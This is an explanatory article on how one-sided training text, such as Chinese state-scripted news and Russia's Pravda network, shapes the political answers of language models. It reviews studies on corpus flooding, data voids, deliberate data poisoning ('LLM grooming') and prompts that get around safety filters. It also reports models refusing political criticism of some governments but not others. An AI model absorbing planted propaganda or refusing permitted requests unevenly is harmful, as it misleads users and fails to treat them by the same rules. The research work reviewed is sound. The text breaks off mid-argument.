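# Political evenhandedness in AI models trained on one-sided text

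## What a training corpus is and how one side can come to dominate it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous collections of text. Governments, parties, companies and private people contribute very unequal amounts of that text, so a model can pick up one side's politics even if none of its developers chose that side. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked "Is China an autocracy?" in Chinese to versions of one model that differed only in the text added to their training. The original version answered that China is autocratic, while the version with added news scripted by the Chinese government answered that it is democratic. Political evenhandedness means treating people who disagree about such questions by the same rules, but it is difficult to say which rules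 when the training text already favors one side.

### How text becomes an answer

A training corpus is the text a language model learns from. Most of it comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a public archive that held text from more than 250 billion pages by February 2024. Developers rarely use the raw archive without first filtering out duplicates and harmful material. FineWeb, one filtered version, still holds over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English.

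In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program shows the model a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The program repeats this across the corpus for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result, a base model, can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of answering questions.

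Post-training shapes how the model responds. Developers give it example conversations to imitate, or reward the answers that human raters prefer and penalise the rest. Some also have a model judge answers against written principles. This stage uses far less text than pretraining, and people at the company choose that text. Public argument about the politics of chatbots has mostly concerned this kind of direct control, such as who owns the model, who regulates it and who changed its instructions.

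A trained chatbot may also look up web pages while it answers and add their text to the model's input. This is called retrieval, and it doesn't change the model's weights. A page can affect answers the day after it goes online and stop affecting them when it disappears, whereas a slant from pretraining stays until further training removes it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave four models articles from claimants' state media and asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. Retrieving a country's articles moved answers toward that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and so aimed at foreigners. The models date from 2024, so the effect may differ in size in current systems.

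### Why frequency and uniformity matter

The best possible next-word predictor reproduces the shares of different wordings in its training corpus, regardless of whether they are true or fair. Suppose that after a certain opening the corpus continues with wording *i* in a share *pᵢ* of cases, and that the model gives this wording the probability *qᵢ*. Pretraining reduces the average penalty −Σ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*, which is smallest when *qᵢ* = *pᵢ* for every wording.

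Crimea makes a convenient example, because the two sides have recognisable wordings. In the articles that Li and colleagues collected, Russian state outlets write that the peninsula "rejoined Russia" and Ukrainian ones that Russia "annexed" it. If nine in ten documents on the subject used the Russian wording, the ideal predictor would give that wording a probability of 90 percent. The real imbalance between the two governments' English-language outlets is larger than that: the comparison drew on 215,984 Russian articles and 4,066 Ukrainian ones. (Plenty of other publishers write about Crimea in English, of course, so this is not the ratio in the whole corpus.)

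Real models only approximate the ideal predictor, since the same opening seldom appears twice in their training text and they have to generalise, but their output still clearly reflects how often things appear in that text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) studied OLMo, a family of models with a fully public training corpus. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products occur in its 7.4 trillion tokens, then asked the models which of two was more popular. The larger model's ranking correlated with the counts at 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order. Fame explains part of this, because people write about famous things, and Wikipedia page views correlated with the counts almost as well, at 0.76. Among the rarest names, however, page views hardly correlated with the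 counts (0.10), while the model's judgements still did to some degree (0.31).

Counting cannot show that frequency is the cause. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the frequencies. They created 50 pairs of fictional people and gave both members of each pair the same facts. They then continued the training of three existing models, varying how much more often one of the shared facts appeared with one person than with the other. The larger the imbalance, the more the models preferred the person linked with that fact more often, even though it was true of both. The direction was the same in all three models, but the effect was about ten times as steep in one as in another, so it would be risky to use these results to estimate how much repetition shifts a model's beliefs in general.

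A side that repeats the same wording has an advantage over a side that argues in its own words, apart from how many documents each produces. Imagine a hundred documents on a disputed event. Forty contain the same official sentence, and the other sixty contradict it in thirty different wordings, each used in two documents. A model that matched these shares exactly would give the official sentence a probability of 40 percent and each rival sentence 2 percent. A chatbot that always produced the most likely sentence would then produce the official one every time, even though most of the documents contradict it. Models do learn that different sentences can mean the same thing, which reduces this advantage.

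Some evidence suggests that training treats scattered and consistent claims differently. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random; in another they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov measured how much probability the correct solution received against every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that merely copied frequencies would score 50 percent. The largest model in this comparison (86 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards) gave the correct solution 59.0 percent against random errors but 48.8 percent against the consistent rule, showing no preference for the truth in the second case. Smaller models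 showed no preference in either case, though the correct solution did have some advantage over one false rule of a different design. The effect is modest, and mathematics is very different from politics, but the result suggests that a learner can partly discount errors that disagree with one another and mostly fails to discount coordinated text.

Word-for-word repetition is among the strongest influences on whether a model can recite a passage, according to the review of earlier experiments in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), but a model that can recite a fact may not be able to use it well. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models that had seen a fact only as one repeated statement were worse at applying it, combining it with other facts or reasoning from its opposite than models that had seen it in varied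 restatements. So the text with the most influence is probably text that makes one claim consistently and in many forms. Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be greatest when it produces a critical mass of material, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and largely confined to one country.

### Flooding, and what people confuse with it

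Flooding, a term from research on censorship, means filling the available text on a subject with one side's material, on purpose or as a by-product of media control. In *Molly Roberts on Censored* (Chen, 2020), the political scientist Margaret Roberts, who also worked on the China experiment, described it as a coordinated effort to spread information that distracts people from current events. Roberts had in mind human readers, who give up when the information they want is hard to find. Distraction is irrelevant to model training, where flooding matters because it raises one side's share of the text.

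Chinese newspapers are the standard example. Waight and colleagues used a collection of 530,694 articles that the central government scripted and directed party and commercial papers to run. They define state-coordinated media as news text that a government scripts or selects, wherever it appears. A subscriber to one paper sees a scripted article once, but a web crawler can collect every paper's copy. The same thing takes much less effort in small languages. Li and colleagues found that state outlets supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in a large multilingual corpus, and that somewhat more than half of those pages come from outlets under editorial control.

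**Censorship** removes or hides text. Roberts's examples include blocking foreign websites, deleting individual posts and reordering search results so that some never appear. Roberts also counts flooding as censorship, since it too keeps people from what they might otherwise have read, but for a training corpus the two need separate names. If a corpus contains ten articles that praise a policy and ten that criticise it, a government can make praise outnumber criticism ten to one either by adding ninety favourable articles or by deleting nine critical ones. A developer who notices the flooding can give more weight to the ten critical articles, but no reweighting can recover what the nine deleted articles contained. A government can also order companies to restrict what their chatbots say about sensitive subjects, a practice that *Political censorship in large language models originating from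 China* examines. This censors the chatbot's answers rather than its training corpus, so it can happen whatever the corpus contains.

**A data void** is a subject on which little reliable text exists, so poor sources dominate what can be found. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term in 2018 for search queries that turn up few or no results, and *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2019) showed how manipulators exploit them. The main difference from flooding is that a void takes very little material to fill. In an example from *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had been killed in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025. Denmark's military has no such instructor. Before the strike, almost the only Jepp Hansen mentioned online was an obscure nineteenth-century emigrant, and several chatbots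 repeated the invented death as fact. The same chatbots did well, with one exception, on the Bucha massacre, which journalists had covered heavily in many languages.

**Data poisoning** is planting text in order to change what a model learns, an intent that is hard to prove. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, around 150 Moscow-based sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week and seem to be aimed at few human readers. Sadeghi treats it as a deliberate attempt to corrupt models and quotes John Mark Dougan, a pro-Kremlin propagandist, telling a Moscow audience that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI developers a filter against such material, so this framing calls for some caution. When NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in March 2025, they repeated the network's claims a third of the time,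 but they often cited a Pravda article, which suggests they more likely retrieved the claims while answering than learned them in training.

State control of the media can have the same effect as poisoning, even when officials aren't trying to influence AI. Chinese officials were scripting newspapers for Chinese readers well before chatbots existed. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight and colleagues write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence model output, but they expect attempts from now on.

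**Unintended skew** can arise without any coordination. People with time, schooling and a habit of writing in public produce more text than others, so their opinions appear more often in a corpus. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples from six open English-language training sets and found 1.7 to 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. The gap was widest in a post-training set. Most documents had no political leaning; only about one in twenty in the pretraining sets did. The classifier made mistakes, but it missed more left-leaning than right-leaning texts when tested on articles, so missed documents are unlikely to explain the gap. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly with the models' positions (0.88), although a correlation over so few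 issues cannot establish that one produced the other.

Publishers' ordinary business decisions also tilt a corpus. A website can list the crawlers it wants to keep out in a file named robots.txt, though compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined these files at several thousand news sites. It found that 60.0 percent of the reputable sites with such a file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had risen from 23 percent in September 2023. If enough newspapers block crawlers, and the crawlers comply, misinformation will make up a larger share of the corpus, even though no newspaper intends that.

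Several of these causes can act at once, and they can be hard to separate in a single figure. Li and colleagues report that the share of English-language state-media pages from editorially controlled outlets, as opposed to independent public broadcasters like the BBC, rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The share jumped in 2016 because controlled outlets more than doubled their pages while the independents held steady. It jumped again in 2024 mainly because the independents' pages fell several-fold as publishers opted out of crawling, while controlled outlets changed comparatively little. Part of the rise also comes from a change in labels, since the 2025 classification moved the American broadcaster that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent. State media of both kinds together made up well under one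 percent of English pages throughout.

### What evenhandedness means

Evenhandedness, as defined above, concerns how a model behaves across many cases, so a single answer seldom shows whether a model has it. Suppose one user asks for a speech in favour of rent control and another asks for one against it. A model follows the same rule for both users if it writes both speeches with equal care or declines both, but not if it writes the first speech and lectures the second user instead.

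People use balance, neutrality, impartiality and evenhandedness interchangeably, though they mean different things. Balance is how much room each position gets in an answer or a corpus. A model can write a perfectly balanced answer, with three paragraphs for each side of the rent-control debate, and still refuse one side's requests for speeches. Neutrality means favouring nobody. A speech for either side isn't neutral, but a model that writes both is being evenhanded. (Philosophers disagree about whether full neutrality is possible.) Impartiality means having no stake in the outcome, as a judge should. A loyal party member who counts ballots by the rules is evenhanded but not impartial.

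Accuracy is agreement with the facts, which may not support both sides equally. If one party's candidates make more false statements in a campaign, a fact-checker who applies the same rule to everybody will correct that party more often. Presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one is called false balance.

"The same rules" still leaves open what the rules should be. The choice also decides what counts as a skew, because a departure has to be a departure from something. The surplus of left-leaning documents that Ceron and colleagues found is a skew if the standard is equal numbers, and no skew if the standard is whatever the corpus happens to contain. Four standards are in contention:

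- Under corpus frequency, a view gets weight in proportion to how often it appears in the text.
- Under expert consensus, a view gets weight in proportion to its support among qualified people.
- Under viewpoint parity, opposing views get equally good treatment, however common or well supported they are.
- Under balanced approval, an answer is neutral if people on each side approve of it highly and about equally.

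## What studies show about state propaganda in model answers

The most thorough evidence that one-sided text affects a chatbot's answers comes from an article by Waight and colleagues, published in *Nature* in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training corpora, so no single test could connect state media to ChatGPT's or Claude's answers. The researchers instead ran six studies. They looked for state-coordinated media in a public corpus, tested whether commercial models had memorised any of it, and added it to the training of an open model. They then compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English, first using their own questions and then real users' questions, and finally extended the comparison to 37 countries.

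### State-coordinated media in a public corpus

The public corpus was CulturaX, which combines five collections of crawled web pages and contains 189.5 million documents in Chinese. The researchers compared these documents with the scripted newspaper articles described above and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an official study app of the Chinese Communist Party.

A page on the project's website, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, describes the matching procedure. A program splits each document into words and counts how often each sequence of five consecutive words occurs. It then calculates the cosine similarity between two texts, Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²), where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the counts of sequence *i* in the first and second text. The result is 0 if the texts have no five-word sequence in common and 1 if they have the same sequences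 in the same proportions. A web document counted as a match if its highest similarity to the state text was at least 0.2. If two texts are the same length and neither repeats a sequence, a similarity of 0.2 means that one sequence in five appears in both.

Unrelated texts rarely share that much wording, so most matches probably derive from state media. But the method doesn't account for how a document uses the wording. An essay that quotes a party speech at length to attack it would count as a match, while a faithful paraphrase of the speech would not.

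About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. Most Chinese web pages have nothing to do with politics, and the share was much higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. It peaked at 24 percent for terms connected with party plenums, the meetings of the party's Central Committee. The share among political documents is more relevant when somebody asks a model about Chinese politics.

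According to the website, the 1.64 percent match rate is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison probably exaggerates the imbalance, because developers often add Wikipedia to their training data separately. However, the match rate also leaves out a lot of official text. Government sites supply a similar share of the Chinese documents, 1.65 percent, but most of those documents are not among the matches.

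Only about 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. The rest had spread through reposts, apps and ordinary web pages. A developer who excluded every known state outlet by web address would therefore keep most of this material, and deduplication would miss reworded copies.

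### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

OpenAI and Anthropic might have filtered such text out before training, so the researchers tested whether five of the companies' models (GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet) could complete phrases from it. As *Memorization Evidence* explains, they used a statistical method to select 1,000 twenty-word phrases distinctive of state media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text. They gave the models the first half of each phrase and asked them to continue it. A phrase counted as memorised if turning the model's continuation into the original would take fewer than four edits per ten characters.

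Waight and colleagues report that the models completed between 3 and 10 percent of the state-media phrases, which was at least as high as their rate for general web text. This makes it very likely that the wording was in the models' training data. It is weaker evidence about where the wording came from, since a model can learn a phrase from a repost or a critical quotation. Official Chinese prose is also formulaic, so a model might guess the end of some slogans without having memorised them.

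### Adding state media to a model's training

To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers needed a model they could train themselves. They chose Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion weights that Meta had made available for download. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* that the model's original training data contained little or no Chinese state media.

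Researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 separately on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other news from state-controlled outlets, and ordinary web pages from CulturaX. They then asked each version about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of a Llama 2 without the extra training. If the extra text had no effect, each version would give the more favourable answer about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese about 80 percent of the time. A version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

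*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* found that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state news and then ordinary web pages. Some of the 80 percent therefore comes from training on Chinese text of any kind, and the fairest measure of what scripting adds is the difference between the version trained on scripted news and the version trained on web pages. That difference may understate the state's total influence, because the web pages contain some state-coordinated media and Chinese censors have removed criticism from the web that the crawlers visited.

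The percentages also measure only how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer adjective counts as much as a switch from "autocracy" to "democracy".

In Good Authority, the researchers warn that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. Llama 2 received the scripted articles in a concentrated batch at the end of its pretraining. A commercial developer mixes such articles with trillions of other words and then puts the model through much longer post-training. The experiment shows that state-coordinated media can push a model in the government's direction, but its 80 percent figure can't be used as an estimate for ChatGPT or Claude.

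The extra training also affected answers in other languages, especially traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, and therefore tokens, with the simplified Chinese used on the mainland. The effect was weaker in English. The researchers therefore predicted that commercial models, if they had learned from Chinese state media, would describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

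### The same questions in Chinese and English

Comparing a model with itself is useful because the company, the model's size and most of its training stay the same. The researchers wrote 18 question templates, such as whether a given person is a good leader, and filled in names including Mao Zedong and Donald Trump. This produced 828 questions, each in both languages.

Nine annotators compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each question had been asked in. Waight and colleagues report that on questions about China, the annotators found the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable in 75.3 percent of comparisons. *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a figure of 52.8 percent for questions about other countries, which is close enough to 50 percent to be chance.

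The researchers also used language models to grade the answers. These graders rated the Chinese version more favourable to China in 72.6 percent of cases for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o, 68.8 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2 percent for Claude 3 Opus. At both companies, the more capable model had the larger gap. GPT-4o graded the OpenAI models and Opus graded the Anthropic ones. Because each also graded its own answers, it is reassuring that the result for GPT-3.5 was close to that of the human annotators.

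Researchers' questions can differ from what people really ask chatbots, so for the fifth study the team used political questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They took 822 questions that users had typed in Chinese and had GPT-4o translate them into English. The answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than those in English in nearly 75 percent of cases for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 68 percent for GPT-4o. The gap was somewhat larger for Sonnet and clearly smaller for GPT-4o than with the researchers' own questions, but its direction was the same in both models.

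### Thirty-seven countries

If media control produces the gap, the gap should also appear in other countries and be larger where governments control more of the press. The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. This condition excludes languages such as Spanish, in which no single government can dominate the available text. The researchers asked the models 6,051 questions about governments and institutions and ranked the countries by the World Press Freedom Index.

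The models described governments with tight media control more favourably in the local language than in English. For countries in the index's worst category, the graders judged Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answer more favourable 75 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the best category. In some countries with a free press, the local-language answers were slightly less favourable than the English ones.

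This result is a correlation, as the researchers say, and many countries with little press freedom are also poorer and have less text online, Turkmenistan being an extreme case. A model that is weak in a language may default to bland official phrases. But scarcity of text can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is also large in Chinese, one of the best-represented languages on the web.

### Could something other than state media explain the gap?

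Nobody outside the companies can repeat the Llama experiment on ChatGPT or Claude, so the role of state media in their answers remains an inference. The most serious alternative explanation is that people may write about rulers more respectfully in some languages than in others, regardless of who controls the press, and that models pick up this habit from the text. The finding that ordinary Chinese web pages also made Llama 2 more favourable to Beijing fits this explanation quite well.

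Other findings fit it less well. If Chinese were simply a more polite language, answers about foreign leaders should also be more favourable in Chinese, but the human annotators found no such difference. Patriotism could explain why only the home country benefits. In that case, though, one would expect a similar gap in the languages of countries with a free press, and there it is small or absent. Waight and colleagues also found that commercial models described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese than in English. Chinese patriotism doesn't predict this, whereas Chinese state media are usually friendly to both governments. (The annotators' figure is an average over all the other countries, so it could conceal differences between them.)

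The Llama experiment is the most direct evidence against language culture as an explanation, because all the added text was in Chinese. Comparing scripted news with other state news is particularly useful because both are news articles. Ordinary web pages contain much less politics, so part of their smaller effect may be due to their subject matter.

Ideally, a study would keep the language constant and vary only the media. Chinese nearly allows this, because mainland China uses simplified characters while Taiwan, which has a free press, uses traditional ones. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news, asked in both scripts and in English. The amount of bias differed significantly between the models and depended on the language. But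 the two scripts don't completely separate the two media environments, since mainland state media changed the answers in traditional Chinese too in the Llama experiment.

Post-training may also contribute to the gap between languages. If a company's raters and example conversations are mostly in English, they might train the model to stop repeating official praise in English but change its answers much less in Chinese or Vietnamese. The praise would still come from the corpus, but the size of the gap would depend on how the company divided its effort across languages.

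None of these studies can separate flooding from censorship either, since no crawl contains the criticism that censors removed.

### Newer models

The models in the *Nature* article are old. Solomon Messing, a co-author, writes that the team ran the audits in 2023 and 2024. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the article leaves open whether future systems will be more or less sensitive to state media. Messing therefore repeated the main studies with models current in spring 2026 and published the results on the project's website.

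*Model Audit* covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered the 828 questions in both languages, and a panel of six LLM graders from different developers compared the answers. All nine models described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese. The mixed panel improves on the original audits, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models graded their own companies' answers.

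The pattern across countries also persisted. Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much more favourable the answers were in the local language than in English. Press freedom therefore accounts statistically for about four-fifths of the variation in this gap across countries (0.89² ≈ 0.79), although other differences between free and unfree countries could still confound the relationship.

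The newer models completed far more of the state-media phrases than the older ones. Part of this increase may come from changes in the test. Messing told the newer models to continue the text without commentary and let them write up to four times as much, and the scoring program searched the whole continuation for the best match. Comparisons within each model are more reliable, and each model again completed state-media phrases at least as often as general web text.

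Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a bias that is present in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable to Beijing than its English one in only 59 percent of comparisons, but its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* instead compared different models in the same language and combined the results in a Bradley–Terry model. This assigns each model *i* a strength *sᵢ*, such that graders consider *i*'s answer more favourable to China than *j*'s with probability *sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*). DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in both languages, with about 40 times the strength of the average model, equivalent to giving the more favourable answer in roughly 98 percent of comparisons with it.

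The replication leaves out every question that a model refused to answer in either language. The original audits included refusals, which usually lost to a substantive answer. The change matters most for models that refuse often. In *Cross-National Audit*'s comparison across countries, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent.

Refusals can also favour a government. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, tested ten commercial models with identical requests for political criticism. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of requests about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok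 4 Fast did not refuse any of the requests.

The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where Chinese and Thai speech laws don't apply. Yet when Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its written reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. This looks more like misplaced legal caution than an effect of how often praise for a king appears in the corpus. It also fails to treat people by the same rules. Claude Sonnet 4 would probably refuse to write a protest flyer against the king for a Thai exile but agree to write one against Trump for an American.

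### The dispute over the Pravda network

Chinese newspapers' effect on models is a by-product of controlling what Chinese readers see. Russia's Pravda network has attracted attention because its operators may be targeting the models. This tactic, called LLM grooming, involves publishing large amounts of material in the hope that developers will train on it or chatbots will find it when they search the web. In a February 2025 report cited in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that influencing AI was probably the network's main purpose.

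The most widely quoted figure comes from NewsGuard's March 2025 test, in which chatbots repeated a Moscow-based network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48.2 percent of cases, sometimes while citing the network, and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024.

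Less than seven weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test and got a very different result. They put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited the Pravda network in 34 answers (8 percent), and used it to support a false claim in only four of those.

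The questions had a large effect on the citations. There were three types of question, and each question produced 32 answers.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that major media have debunked | "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's report | "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" | 160 | 14 (9%) |
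| Obscure claims that match Pravda stories | "Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian Iskander missile?" | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The study's reported citation rate of 8 percent would have been zero if it had tested only well-known claims, and about 12 percent if it had tested only obscure ones. Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues drew their questions from real conversations, so neither result is an estimate of how often ordinary users receive Russian propaganda.

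The obscurity of the claims doesn't explain the whole difference from NewsGuard's 33 percent. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard questions, the rate for those questions would be only 13 percent. How the questions are asked probably matters too. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions, and they criticise NewsGuard for using prompts designed to get around safety filters. They also object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of prompts or its coding rules, and that it counted claims as repeated even when chatbots had flagged them as disinformation. This last objection is hard to reconcile with NewsGuard's separate category for debunked claims, but outsiders can't settle the point without the coding rules.

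The selection of chatbots also matters, because they behaved so differently that an average over ten can easily differ from an average over four. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations and cited the network in more than a quarter of its answers. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini never cited it, although Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than grooming does. They argue that if grooming had worked, the network should appear in answers to all kinds of questions, including well-known ones, but it appeared only where reliable reporting was scarce. They add that the network copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, which they wouldn't expect from someone trying to exploit gaps in coverage.

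This is good evidence that the network has little influence on well-reported subjects. It is weaker evidence about grooming, because the grooming and data-void explanations are compatible. Anyone who publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without looking for them, and may well have hoped to do so.

### Why training and retrieval need different tests

A chatbot's citations show which pages it looked up, but little about what the model learned in training. A model that learned a false claim in pretraining could repeat it without citing anything. Most of the false answers in Alyukov and colleagues' study came from Gemini, which never cited the Pravda network. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or guessed. The researchers consider guessing unlikely because several chatbots gave the same false answer to the same question. However, two chatbots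 that guess on a yes-or-no question can easily agree.

News coverage has often confused training data with the data that chatbots retrieve. Meduza's headline refers to training data, while Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating retrieved data. The distinction matters for remedies because dropping a site from search results does not remove a claim already in a model's weights.

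Alyukov and colleagues report in their appendices that chatbots were less likely to cite sources under Russian state control when the researchers asked from Manchester than when they asked from Bern. A model's weights don't change with the user's location, so the difference probably comes from the search results the chatbots retrieved.

To test for an effect of training, researchers can switch off web search and ask the model questions, or ask it to complete distinctive phrases, as Waight and colleagues did. The strongest test is to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training data includes the suspect text. To test for an effect of retrieval, researchers can switch search on, record every page the chatbot uses, and repeat the questions from different places and on different days. Asking the same chatbot the same questions with and without search would show how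 much training and retrieval each contribute. Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues made this comparison, so their results don't show whether the Pravda network has changed any model's weights.

Articles from the Pravda network can reach training data indirectly. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab reported in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly used the network's sites as sources. Wikipedia is one of the most common sources of training data. Once a claim enters a Wikipedia article, it loses its connection with the original site, so a developer who blocked all 150 Pravda sites would still collect it.

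### Paywalls and free state media

State media also benefit from being free. *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes how chatbots favour pages that their users can open when they retrieve sources. Many prominent Western news sites charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers, while state outlets do neither, so chatbots often send users to state media.

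FDD is too sweeping when it attributes the blocking to AI companies' failure to pay for access, because several companies have signed licences with individual publishers. Still, a commercial newspaper loses income when a chatbot gives away its reporting, while a government that funds a news agency to spread its views gains when more people read the material or a chatbot repeats it.

The same incentives affect pretraining, where their effects probably last longer. Crawlers collect what is open, and reputable news sites block them far more often than misinformation sites do (see the figures in the previous section). If a newspaper blocks crawlers while a company is assembling its corpus, the newspaper's reporting from that period may be missing from the model for as long as the model is in use. Licences can fill this gap for large publishers in major languages, but they are less likely to do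 so for an independent newspaper in Kazakh or Khmer, languages in which state outlets already supply a larger share of the text.

### Slant and single false claims

Researchers can check a false claim against the facts, but slant (consistently favourable or unfavourable treatment) is harder to identify because an answer can be slanted without containing a false sentence. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro describes China's legal system in English as "fundamentally fair and just". Many people would reject that judgement, but no document refutes it in the way that Denmark's military records refute the story of the dead F-16 instructor.

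The two problems can have a common cause. NewsGuard tested eleven chatbots in English and Mandarin on ten false claims from Chinese state media and pro-China social media users. The chatbots did worse in Mandarin, which NewsGuard attributes to state-sponsored content on Mandarin-language websites. Waight and colleagues give much the same explanation for the gap in favourability they found.

The evidence for slant is still stronger than the evidence on single false claims. Two generations of commercial models from several companies have slanted in the same direction, and the Llama experiment shows that state-coordinated media can cause slant. It remains uncertain how large the slant is in ordinary use and how much of it comes from state media. Findings on single false claims depend heavily on the questions and the chatbot, and most concern obscure subjects and web search.

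Slant is also harder for users to notice when an answer comes from the model's weights. Users who see a Pravda link can at least look up who runs the site, but an answer from the weights has no link. In the words of the *Nature* article, it "severs information and opinion from their source".

Comparing a model's answers in Chinese and English cannot show which answer is neutral. English-language writing about China also reflects its writers' interests, and the same gap would appear if the Chinese answers were fair and the English ones too harsh. A developer could close the gap by making the Chinese answers more critical, the English ones more favourable, or both, and the audits give no reason to prefer any of these.

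## Corpus frequency as the standard of balance

A developer who wants to correct a slanted model needs to know how a balanced one would answer. The simplest proposal is to use the proportions of views in the training corpus as the standard, so that a model counts as skewed only if post-training or a company's instructions move it away from them.

The best case for this standard has four premises:

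- The corpus records what people have written, so its proportions reflect what people think.
- Anyone who changes those proportions has to decide which texts deserve more weight.
- People who make such decisions have political views, and these will influence the result.
- A developer who leaves the corpus alone makes no such decision.

If all four are true, leaving the corpus alone is the only way to build a model without adding somebody's politics to it. The worry about editors is reasonable, since a small group of employees at one company would be deciding what millions of users read. But the argument also depends on the claim that a corpus reflects what people think, which is false wherever people copy text.

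### Copies and independent reports

Suppose ten newspapers report that a new dam is safe. Before reading them, a reader puts the odds that the dam is safe at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. If a newspaper is twice as likely to report that the dam is safe when it is safe as when it isn't, then by Bayes' rule each independent report doubles the odds.

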